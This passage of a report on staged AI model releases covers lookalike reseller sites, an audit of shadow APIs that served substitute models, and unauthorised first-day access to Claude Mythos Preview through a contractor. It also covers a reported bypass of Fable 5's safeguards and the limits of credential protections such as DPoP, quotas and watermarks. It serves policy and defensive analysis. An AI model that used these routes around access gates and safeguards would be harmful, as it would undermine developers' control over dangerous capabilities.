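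Others wanted only the model's name, "Nano Banana". Google said that one person registered two web addresses containing the name on 14 August, two days after the model appeared on LMArena and 12 days before the announcement. According to Domain Name Wire (2025), Google alleged that this person redirected one address to the other and reposted Google's own posts on X to suggest a connection with the company. Google lost the case over the first address. The panellist found too little evidence that the name had become a trademark in such a short time, and noted that Google had not publicly claimed it as one.

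Others can easily exploit a codename that becomes famous before its owner has claimed it, and Google seems not to have expected this risk when it tested in public. Google's legal position later improved. Domain Name Wire (2026) reported that Google won its other early case and that four later panels also accepted its rights in the name. The ADR Forum ruling on the second address mentions a consumer who had complained to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, of being defrauded.

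Once Google released Nano Banana, anyone could build a service on it by paying for the API. In *Riding the Nano Banana Wave*, an article from a university project in Amsterdam, Weltevreden (2025) counted more than 150 websites that offered the model through Google's official API, though the article later gives the number as more than 85. Almost all were named "Nano Banana" or something similar, and most did not disclose who ran them or where.

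Most of these sites charged, and some charged more than Google did. One lookalike, which changed one letter of the name, sold packages from $7.90 to $55.90, according to dev.ua. Maginative's *The Viral AI Image Editor Everyone's Going Bananas Over?* gives Google's launch price as $0.039 per image through the API, so the cheapest package cost as much as about 200 images from Google. Google also complained to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, about a paid AI service that used the name and referred to Google. The service's operators did not reply.

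Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of which models these sites ran. PCQuest states that one prominent lookalike did not use Google's model, while Weltevreden treats the sites he counted as users of the official API. Neither explains how they established this. Weltevreden's account is plausible for most sites after 26 August, because the genuine model was then cheap and easy to buy, but it could not have been true of any site before that date.

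In September 2025, Indian police warned of risks worse than overcharging from fake nano-banana platforms. OECD's *Google Gemini Nano Banana AI Trend Sparks Privacy and Fraud Risks* (2025) classed this as a hazard rather than an incident, because the articles it had collected contained warnings but no reports of actual harm. heise online's *Nano Banana* also warned of many fake apps after the model took Google's Gemini app to the top of Apple's App Store.

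### Seedance 2.0 in China and abroad

The demand for nano-banana lookalike sites should have fallen after two weeks, when Google released the model in many countries at once. People outside China waited three times as long for Seedance 2.0, and Americans waited even longer.

ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 to beta users in China in February 2026. LatestLY dates its debut to 12 February. The model could produce realistic scenes from a short description, and clips with famous characters soon spread online. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent ByteDance letters demanding that it stop infringing their copyright. Their trade body, the Motion Picture Association, sent its own letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). ByteDance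 had promised more safeguards by then, but the association wanted "far more than general statements".

The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch* reports that ByteDance had planned to release the model worldwide in mid-March, with an API for companies and an app for consumers. LatestLY gives an earlier API date, 24 February, so ByteDance may have postponed it twice. The Information reported that the global launch was on hold, citing two people with direct knowledge. *ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes* (2026) says that Reuters could not immediately verify this and that ByteDance did not comment. The report was probably right, since the mid-March date passed without a release.

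Chinese customers kept their access throughout. Caixin Global (2026) reported on 17 March that Seedance 2.0 was popular with makers of short dramas and cost 28 to 46 yuan per million tokens, the unit in which ByteDance bills for video. Because the model was on sale in China but unreleased in other countries, anyone who could buy access in China and sell it abroad had a strong incentive to do so.

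Third-party advertising for Seedance 2.0 began before the model's launch. In a press release of 10 February, a company in Washington state announced that it had "officially launched" Seedance 2.0 on its own website. The company didn't mention ByteDance and attributed the product to its own "Seedream 5.0 architecture", although Seedream is the name of ByteDance's image models. The release doesn't make clear whether customers would get ByteDance's model, a different one or nothing.

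Other companies were more careful. RecentlyHeard's *This New AI Video Tool From China's Bytedance Is Wowing Early Users*, a repost of a CNET article, found two video services that seemed to be planning to add Seedance 2.0, one of which said the model would arrive later in February. In an April press release, that company announced that developers around the world could use the model with "no waitlist". By then it may well have had ByteDance's permission, but an outsider could not have told from the two announcements.

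ByteDance began widening official access on 26 March, 42 days after the Chinese debut. The Straits Times' *ByteDance quietly rolls out video generator SeeDance 2.0 globally* reports that CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, added the model for some paying users in Africa, South America, the Middle East and South-east Asia. CapCut promised safeguards against unauthorised use of people's likenesses and intellectual property. The United States was not among the first markets, and it was unclear whether ByteDance had settled with the studios.

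ByteDance has continued to release in stages, and each stage gives lookalike sites something new to advertise. In July, 凤凰网's *Seedance 2.5将于7月16开放API* (2026), citing an insider, reported that the company would open the API for the next version on 16 July, giving its largest customers access 48 hours before everyone else. The schedule slipped, and ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced the launch of Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. 凤凰网's *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测* (2026) then reported that public testing of the API was expected to start on 7 August, at prices about 50% higher than before. In October, ByteDance offered a 4K version to only 20 studios and directors, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026).

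### Four kinds of site

The sites differ in what happens to a customer's prompt after it leaves the page.

| Kind of site | Where the prompt goes | What the model's developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed reseller | To the real model, with the developer's agreement | End the agreement |
| Relay on someone else's account | To the real model, with a credential that the site has no right to use | Revoke the credential |
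| Site serving a different model | To a cheaper or freely available model | Complain about the name |
| Plain fraud | Nowhere | Warn the public and report the site |

Adobe is a licensed reseller of nano-banana, which it arranged to build into its design software. A small website that pays for its own API key and follows the developer's terms is in much the same position, even if its name wrongly suggests that it belongs to Google.

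A site that relays requests through someone else's account, as in the Azure case, also delivers the real model until the developer finds the credential. For Seedance 2.0, the operator could have used an ordinary customer's account in China instead of a stolen key. The buyer gets what the site promised but has no claim on the developer when the service stops, and their prompts and uploaded pictures pass through an operator they don't know.

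When a site advertises one model but serves another, customers pay for a product they don't get. The developer of the advertised model can't stop this by revoking access, because it never gave the site any. People may also blame that developer for poor or offensive results that came from someone else's model.

Some sites that claim to offer a model are frauds that don't provide one. teiss' *Google* describes a campaign that Mandiant, Google's security company, attributed to a group apparently based in Vietnam. Since mid-2024, the group had run websites that imitated services such as Luma AI and Kling AI, and had advertised them on social media. Visitors who asked for a video received malicious software. Kaspersky, another security company, has found the same trick with chatbots. TelecomTalk reports that fake ChatGPT apps made up 49% of the attacks Kaspersky counted, and fake versions of Claude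 and Gemini 18% each.

A site can also change from one kind to another. If a developer cuts off a relay, the operator can refund the customers, find another credential or quietly switch the site to a cheaper model. The last option costs the least and keeps the subscription revenue.

### Why visitors can rarely tell

In every case, visitors see a text box, the name of a well-known model and some sample pictures, which the operator may have copied from the developer's announcement. They cannot tell from an ordinary browser whether the site uses the model it names.

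The output is also weak evidence of which model a site is using. Image and video models give different results each time, even for the same prompt, so one disappointing clip doesn't show that the site is using a different model. Several companies sell models of similar quality, so a good clip could have come from any of them. Someone who had used the real model extensively might notice a difference, but they would already have access to it. Before an official release, most customers have nothing to compare the output with.

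Hidden data in the file doesn't prove which model made it, since an operator can replace that data, as the Azure network allegedly did. Operators can also make up assurances. In the market for language models, several resellers now use badges to claim that their models have passed verification.

People looking for access to a model can start with its developer. Aruco, a French website, recommends Google's own sites and apps for nano-banana. A developer's list of partners is equally useful for finding licensed resellers. This approach works well for released models, but people in countries where the developer offers no access have to wait, and third-party sites exist because people don't want to.

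### An audit of unofficial resellers

The best evidence about what unofficial resellers deliver covers only language models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which they define as services that use their own credentials to sell access to well-known companies' models, bypass those companies' regional restrictions, and don't document where they send requests.

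To find the services, the researchers took 2,113 papers with public code from two large AI conferences in 2024 and identified 92 projects that used language models through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. They found 17 services, which appeared in 187 papers. The operators of 15 did not clearly identify themselves, and four of the services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

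The tests covered three popular services and eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 combinations. They ran between September and December 2025 and used the official APIs as the baseline.

Their main method was fingerprinting, in which a program sends a model carefully chosen questions and measures how close its answers are to those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right one but were unusually far from the official version, and the other ten passed comfortably. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six set-ups of their own, where they knew the right answer, it was correct 96% of the time and wrongly flagged a genuine one in 3% of trials. At that rate, 24 combinations would produce less than one false alarm on average, so error alone can't explain the result.

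Some of the mismatches look like cheating. Two services claimed to sell GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, but their answers matched a small open model called GLM-4-9B, and one of the two charged the full official price. Others are harder to interpret because the substitute may not have been worse than the model ordered. In four of the eleven failures, the answers matched a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

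A second test compared the spread of answers from each service with the spread from the official API. The two differed significantly in 40 of 66 comparisons.

Even the real model can perform badly through a third-party service. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 83.82% through Google. The researchers suspect that the services limited how much the model could reason, which would save money. A video reseller could similarly save money by generating videos at a lower quality than the customer paid for.

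Price did not predict how well a service reproduced the official results. Zhang and colleagues say this "directly refutes" the idea that more expensive services are more faithful, which is too strong for a sample of 24. Their estimate is so imprecise that there could be a moderate effect in either direction. Still, a buyer can't rely on a high price as a sign of quality.

The findings apply to three services during four months, and the researchers do not extend them to the other 14. Nor do they show that 46% of the sites selling nano-banana or Seedance ran something else. Video sellers have at least as strong an incentive to substitute a cheaper model, because video costs far more to generate than text, though customers may notice a bad video sooner than a slightly worse answer.

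An audit of this kind also needs the official model for comparison. Researchers could have tested the nano-banana sites from 26 August 2025, when Google's API became available. In the weeks when Seedance 2.0 was sold only in China, a researcher elsewhere would have needed a colleague with a Chinese account, or would have had to buy access from the same sort of site they wanted to test.

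## Claude Mythos Preview and government-approved access in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a language model and doesn't make images or video, but it is relevant here because its gate was meant to prevent serious harm. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the model to organisations it had chosen, to keep it away from people who might use it for cyberattacks. Others reportedly gained access on the first day. In June, the US government began to take part in such decisions. It made Anthropic cut off access to two newer models and asked OpenAI to release another model first to a short list of customers.

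### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. That day, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company thought the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely within the year. Anthropic offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or protect important software.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, puts the number of participants at 40 major technology firms. Anthropic's page for the programme, *Project Glasswing*, names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic later put the total at roughly 50, so AFP probably counted only the second group.

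Anthropic attributes the security skills of Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to its skill with software in general, because a model that can understand and change a complex program can also find its weak points. Defenders who want to repair those weak points and attackers who want to exploit them can send requests that look much the same. This makes filtering harder than it is for an image service, which can refuse to make nude pictures and still do most of what its customers want. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to offer these abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It therefore had to rely on its list of approved organisations to prevent much of the misuse that filters prevent for DALL·E.

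The programme was meant to give defenders time. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. Until then, the partners could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It reported that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

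That count is Anthropic's own, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the slow part of the work, but its June post doesn't say how many the partners had fixed. Daily Sabah also notes that critics accused the company of overhyping the technology. An AI company benefits from a reputation for unusually powerful models, but Anthropic also gave up revenue by withholding this one from most of its customers.

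In the same June post, Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the post does not describe them. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced security tools eventually. It could hardly examine that many individually, as it could with 50 partners or perhaps 200.

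### The group that got in on the first day

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they belonged to a private Discord channel and had had access since the day of the announcement. They used several methods, including the access one of them had through a job at an Anthropic contractor, according to Daily Sabah.

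The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites to test it, and not for cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source also said the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

An Anthropic spokesperson told AFP that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through the computer environment of one of its vendors. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. If this is right, the group gained access to the model but not to its weights.

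Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation, so it is still unknown how many people used the model, how many requests they made and when their access ended. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg's report, which came two weeks after the announcement. The spokesperson's wording suggests it had not, but a company might choose the same words if it already knew and did not want to say so.

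The evidence of harmless use is fairly weak. CBS News says that Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter, and someone close to the group would have had a reason to play down what it did. The claim is still plausible, because people who seek out unreleased models are often just curious about them, and no report links the group to an attack. Building websites would also have been unlikely to attract attention, since monitoring for cyberattacks targets suspicious requests and these were ordinary.

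Little harm seems to have resulted, but the gate still failed at its main task. Anthropic had restricted the model to avoid relying on users' good intentions, but for about two weeks it may have depended on them. A small number of unauthorised users is less reassuring here than with a leaked image generator, which usually does its damage through many outputs, because one serious flaw in a bank's or hospital's software could be enough for an attacker.

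### Contractors as a way in

Anthropic had focused on choosing customers, but the group reportedly got in through a vendor. Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models. Their workers need access to do this work, and may need it well before a launch, but they aren't customers, so the selection of Glasswing partners doesn't cover them.

Such workers can also have wider access than a customer. A Glasswing partner received one unreleased model, while the vendor's environment gave access to several, if Bloomberg's source was right about the other models. This makes some sense, since a firm that helps with development may work on upcoming models, but it means that the people furthest from the developer's supervision can have some of the most valuable access.

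Unlike the artists who opened Sora to the public in 2024, the contractor's worker had no direct relationship with the developer as a tester. A developer signs a contract with a vendor, which hires and supervises staff the developer may never meet. The developer can require background checks and forbid sharing, but it relies on the vendor to enforce both.

A developer can reduce the risk by giving each worker a separate credential that opens only the model they are working on and expires when the assignment ends. Work is also easier to supervise on the developer's managed computers than at home. These precautions cost money and slow the vendor down. Nobody outside Anthropic and its vendor knows which of them were in place in April, so it's hard to say whether the failure came from carelessness or from a determined insider whom reasonable precautions would not have stopped.

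All of this can apply to image and video models too. A laboratory that hires outside firms to help develop a video generator has to let those firms' workers use it.

### The executive order of 2 June

The US government began with a voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on the day Anthropic announced its expansion of Glasswing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of government systems, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

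The agencies also had 60 days to design a framework with developers. The framework would let a developer ask whether its model was covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before even selected companies get the model, though news reports generally described this as a review before public release. For a programme like Glasswing, the government would be the first outsider to have access. The draft had asked for up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, but the industry argued that this would slow down releases.

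The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can therefore decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The paper also warns that hackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details about many companies' models.

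Early government access has a version of the contractor problem, because it adds another group of people who can use a model before its release. The order makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, but leaves the details to the agencies.

### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. The government intervened long before then with export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

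Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

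Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The directive's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Because the two models were the same underneath, a bypass of Fable 5 might in principle give the public capabilities meant only for selected defenders. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a China-linked group would use the bypass, but treats it as unconfirmed because it came from anonymous sources.

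Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. It said the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an attack. The company tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, said he had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. O'Brien (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* as saying that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the government's action.

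The officials' caution is easier to defend than the way they acted on it. A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it still lacked safeguards robust enough for a general release of these abilities. With Fable 5, it tried to solve the problem by also blocking many harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past the safeguards would still be far from anything dangerous. An official who heard of a bypass three days after the launch could not have known at once whether it was one of these minor cases. A short pause to find out would have been reasonable, but officials stated no technical reason for their order, which made it hard for Anthropic to fix the problem and for outsiders to judge the decision.

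Part of the difficulty was that developers and governments had no common measure of how bad a bypass is. Anthropic afterwards proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
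- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same. A shared scale might prevent some disputes of this kind, but people would still disagree about the scores.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to The Next Web, when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to tell officials about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. It separately promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

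### The approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI showed the government its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its release plans in advance. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. O'Brien reports that there were roughly 20 partners and that OpenAI had not named any of them.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it sent officials a list. O'Brien says the administration had to approve the customers, and Quartz (2026) calls the result a government-curated access list. O'Brien's and Quartz's descriptions are probably more accurate, because the public release also waited for the administration's approval.

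O'Brien explains that officials had become more worried about advanced models since Anthropic's warnings about Mythos. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had alarmed Washington by more or less describing Mythos as a cyber weapon, but conceded that there was "some truth to it". Quartz lists Sol's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity among the reasons for the scrutiny of that model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions.

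OpenAI judged Sol to be below its own highest level of cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

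The same post gives some indication of how much time Project Glasswing gave defenders. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one security benchmark while producing about a third as much text. The report came 80 days after Anthropic's announcement, much sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had forecast at the beginning of June. The result is from a single test run by a competitor, and OpenAI was also restricting access to its model. Still, defenders who had counted on having until the end of the year had good reason to hurry.

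OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to it as a "long-term default". It argued that government control of access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including developers, businesses, partners abroad and the defenders the restrictions are supposed to help. It wanted a repeatable process for future releases instead. The complaint about defenders is strong, because about 20 organisations can't protect most of the world's software. Nobody published the organisations' names, so outsiders could not tell whether they were the ones that most needed the model.

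The preview was also meant to show whether Sol's safeguards interfered with legitimate work. A group of 20 could report some of those problems, but large organisations in direct contact with OpenAI are not much like the ordinary programmers who would use the model later.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, without a law, a process or oversight. Anthropic made a similar point about its own case. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

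The executive order did not give the administration the power to require approval, and OpenAI said it limited its release in response to a request. The company may not have felt free to refuse. Two weeks earlier, the government had taken Anthropic's main products off the market with a single letter, and OpenAI needed the government's goodwill for a wide release. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme.

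### How the restrictions ended

All three formal restrictions were short.

| Model | Restriction | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend it for everyone | 12 June | Controls lifted on 30 June, access back on 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | The same export controls | 12 June | Some US organisations approved on 26 June, controls lifted on 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers, at the government's request | 26 June | Public release from 9 July |

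Sol's limited stage lasted 13 days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director were involved in the approval. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

It is less clear how widely available Mythos 5 was. The Commerce Department said in a letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that exporting the Mythos and Fable models no longer required a licence. Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored access to both. But Quartz reported on 9 July that Mythos 5 was still restricted to a narrow set of American organisations.

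Anthropic's post of 30 June probably explains the difference. In it, Anthropic said it had restored Mythos 5 for the approved US organisations and was still coordinating with the government to give access to the other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. Partners outside the United States were therefore still waiting for the model more than a week after the legal bar on giving it to them ended.

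## What the cases mean for releasing models in stages

OpenAI's waitlist for DALL·E 2 has no known bypass. The other gates failed in different ways, or attracted sites that claimed to offer a way around them.

| What was gated | Credential that failed | Who passed it on | How long it lasted | Known harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | None known | Nobody known | Does not apply | None from a bypass | OpenAI opened sign-up after nearly six months |
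| Stable Diffusion's weights, 2022 | Permission to download, in return for a promise not to share | Unknown | Perhaps five days before the official release, and permanent | Reported sexual deepfakes of celebrities | Stability AI released the weights to everyone |
| DALL·E on Azure, 2024 | Customers' API keys | Thieves and resellers | At least 53 days | Thousands of harmful images, according to Microsoft | Microsoft replaced 379 keys and sued |
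| Sora, 2024 | Early-access credential | About 20 artists, in protest | About three hours | 217 videos, no serious harm known | OpenAI suspended every tester |
| nano-banana, 2025 | None, since users never held one | Nobody | Does not apply | A fraud complaint about a lookalike site | Google contested the web addresses |
| The Sora 2 app, 2025 | Invite codes | Members who sold them | Up to 29 days | None traced to a bought code | OpenAI warned sellers and later dropped the codes |
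| Seedance 2.0 outside China, 2026 | None confirmed | Unknown | Up to 42 days before the wider release | None confirmed | ByteDance promised safeguards and widened access |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor's access, among other methods | Reportedly someone who worked for the contractor | About two weeks before the press reported it | None known | Anthropic investigated |

Theft was the main problem only in the Azure case. The Sora artists, the sellers of Sora 2 codes and probably the contractor's worker had legitimate access and shared it. How long a leak lasts seems to depend a lot on whether the people behind it want attention, as the artists did and the Azure thieves did not. The table can't show how often gates fail, because it leaves out any leak that nobody noticed or reported.

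### Which purposes survive a leak

A leak lasting a few hours does little damage to early access as a safety test. OpenAI kept everything it had learned from nine months of Sora testing, and the visitors' prompts presumably added to its records. Steady resale of access makes the test less informative, because the developer can still see how people use the model but no longer knows whether they are the testers it chose. If the weights leak, the developer receives no records from people who run their own copies.

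Gating also limits the damage from faults that nobody has found yet. This protection mostly holds during a short leak if the filters keep working, but resale weakens it as the number of buyers grows. It ends once someone outside the developer has a copy of the weights, because the developer can't repair that copy, and its earlier safety tests may not apply to it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a language model, with less than $200 of computing.

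Gates meant to exclude particular people are the most fragile. Resale defeats them completely, because a seller has no reason to ask why the buyer wants the model. Even three hours of access to a model like Mythos Preview might be enough for a skilled attacker who already knows which software to examine. Defenders lose less from a short leak, and the flaws they have repaired stay repaired. But their head start ends once attackers can buy access or run a copy.

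Early access can also save computing capacity, and it mostly still did so when people bypassed the gates. The Sora demo used little of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI could tolerate the resale of Sora 2 codes because it had set how many codes each account received. Leaked weights run on other people's machines, so they use none of the developer's capacity. The Azure thieves were an exception, because they used up service that customers had paid for.

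A few hours of unauthorized access can ruin only one purpose of a staged release, publicity, as the headlines about the Sora protest showed. The sale of Sora 2 invite codes probably did not harm OpenAI's image, since it showed that people would pay for access.

### A ceiling on the number of outputs

A laboratory can work out in advance how much a leak of hosted access could produce. If *c* credentials leak, each allows at most *r* outputs an hour, and the laboratory revokes them all after *t* hours, then:

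**number of outputs ≤ c × r × t**

In an invented example, the credentials of 20 testers leak. Each tester's credentials allow 30 clips an hour, and the laboratory revokes them all after three hours. Strangers can make at most 20 × 30 × 3 = 1,800 clips, no matter how many of them visit.

The real number will usually be lower. Visitors to the Sora demo made 217 videos in about three hours, or roughly 72 an hour. At that rate, a leak lasting 53 days, as the Azure thefts did, would have produced about 92,000. These two cases differed in duration far more than tester programmes are likely to differ in number of credentials or model speed, so faster detection is probably the best investment for most laboratories.

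The calculation also shows how much one missed credential can add. Suppose the laboratory in the example finds 19 of the 20 credentials after three hours but misses the last one for a week. The ceiling rises to 19 × 30 × 3 + 30 × 168 = 6,750 clips, about three-quarters of them from the missed credential.

The formula works only with a fixed number of credentials. Each new Sora 2 account came with four more invite codes, so the number could keep growing as long as OpenAI issued them. Nobody can revoke leaked weights, and people can keep copying them without limit.

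The number of outputs is also a poor measure of harm. If 1% of the 1,800 clips were abusive and got past the filters, those 18 clips could be devastating for the people shown in them.

### Protecting the credential

Each of these protections lowers at least one factor in the formula.

| Protection | What it lowers | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Hours, after a theft | A tester who keeps renewing the token for others |
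| Tokens bound to a key | Number of credentials a thief can use | A tester who forwards strangers' requests |
| Quotas | Outputs per hour or day | Misuse spread over many accounts |
| Monitoring of usage | Hours, by revealing unusual traffic | A relay that stays within the tester's normal use |
| Marks that identify the tester | Hours, by showing whose credential to revoke | Someone who removes the mark or doesn't mind being found |
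| Revocation of one tester | Hours, because it is cheaper to act quickly | Other testers who are willing to restart the leak |

Most of the other measures depend on giving each tester a separate token. If the token expires after an hour, a thief who copies it can use it for at most an hour. But the tester's software often also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens, and a thief who takes both can keep renewing access. Expiry doesn't stop a tester from sharing access on purpose, because the tester can renew the token as usual.

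Two internet standards extend OAuth, a common system for issuing access tokens. Both deal with token theft by tying a token to a cryptographic key. The holder signs data with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The older standard, RFC 8705, works at the level of the connection (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020, *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*). When the holder's software connects, it presents a certificate with its public key and proves that it has the private key. The service that issues the token links it to a fingerprint of the certificate. When the token later arrives with a request, the model's server checks that this fingerprint matches the certificate used for the current connection, and refuses the request if it doesn't.

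This method is awkward for people who use a web browser. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative in which the software signs a short statement for each request. The statement contains the request's address and type, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The server checks the signature against the public key linked to the token, so a thief who has only the token can't produce a valid request.

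Neither method can stop a tester who is willing to share access, because the tester still has the private key. The tester's server can put a stranger's prompt in its own request and sign it. The laboratory then receives a genuine token and signature. The signature shows which key signed the request, but not who wrote the prompt.

Fett and colleagues describe a similar limit for malicious code that runs inside a user's own application. The code can use the key without stealing it, and they leave this threat out of the standard because there is "most likely no feasible defense" at that level. Such code could also sign statements dated in the future for a thief to use later. A server can prevent this by choosing a new, unpredictable value that each statement must include, but a tester forwarding requests can sign that value too.

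Binding access tokens to a private key would still have blocked the Sora demo in the form it took. The artists would have had to move the key to Hugging Face along with the token, or pass every prompt through a tester's computer. If the key can't leave the tester's device, strangers can reach the model only through that device, and the laboratory can cut them all off by refusing that key. However, RFC 9449 lets the tester's software choose the key, so the laboratory would also need to check that the device protects it.

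Quotas work against both thieves and willing testers because they apply no matter who wrote the prompt. A limit of 60 requests a day would have been about ten times the average Sora tester's use, but it would have been too low for the filmmaker who needed hundreds of clips to get a usable one. A lab can raise the quota for such users on request.

A daily cap becomes more useful the longer a leak lasts. In the invented example, a cap of 100 clips a day changes nothing in the first three hours, when each credential can produce only 90. But it limits the credential that the laboratory overlooked for a week to about 700 clips instead of 5,040.

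A laboratory could put a hidden mark in each clip to identify the tester's account that produced it. Such a mark would be more specific than the general marks for AI-generated files that Gipiškis and colleagues describe. Nine bits are enough to distinguish 300 testers, since 2^9 = 512, but a practical mark needs more to survive compression and editing. Someone can remove data attached to the file, and may be able to damage a mark in the picture itself. A mark also identifies the account rather than the person, so a mark on a picture made with a stolen Azure key would have identified the victim of the theft. Marks would have done little to deter the Sora artists, because many of them signed their letter.

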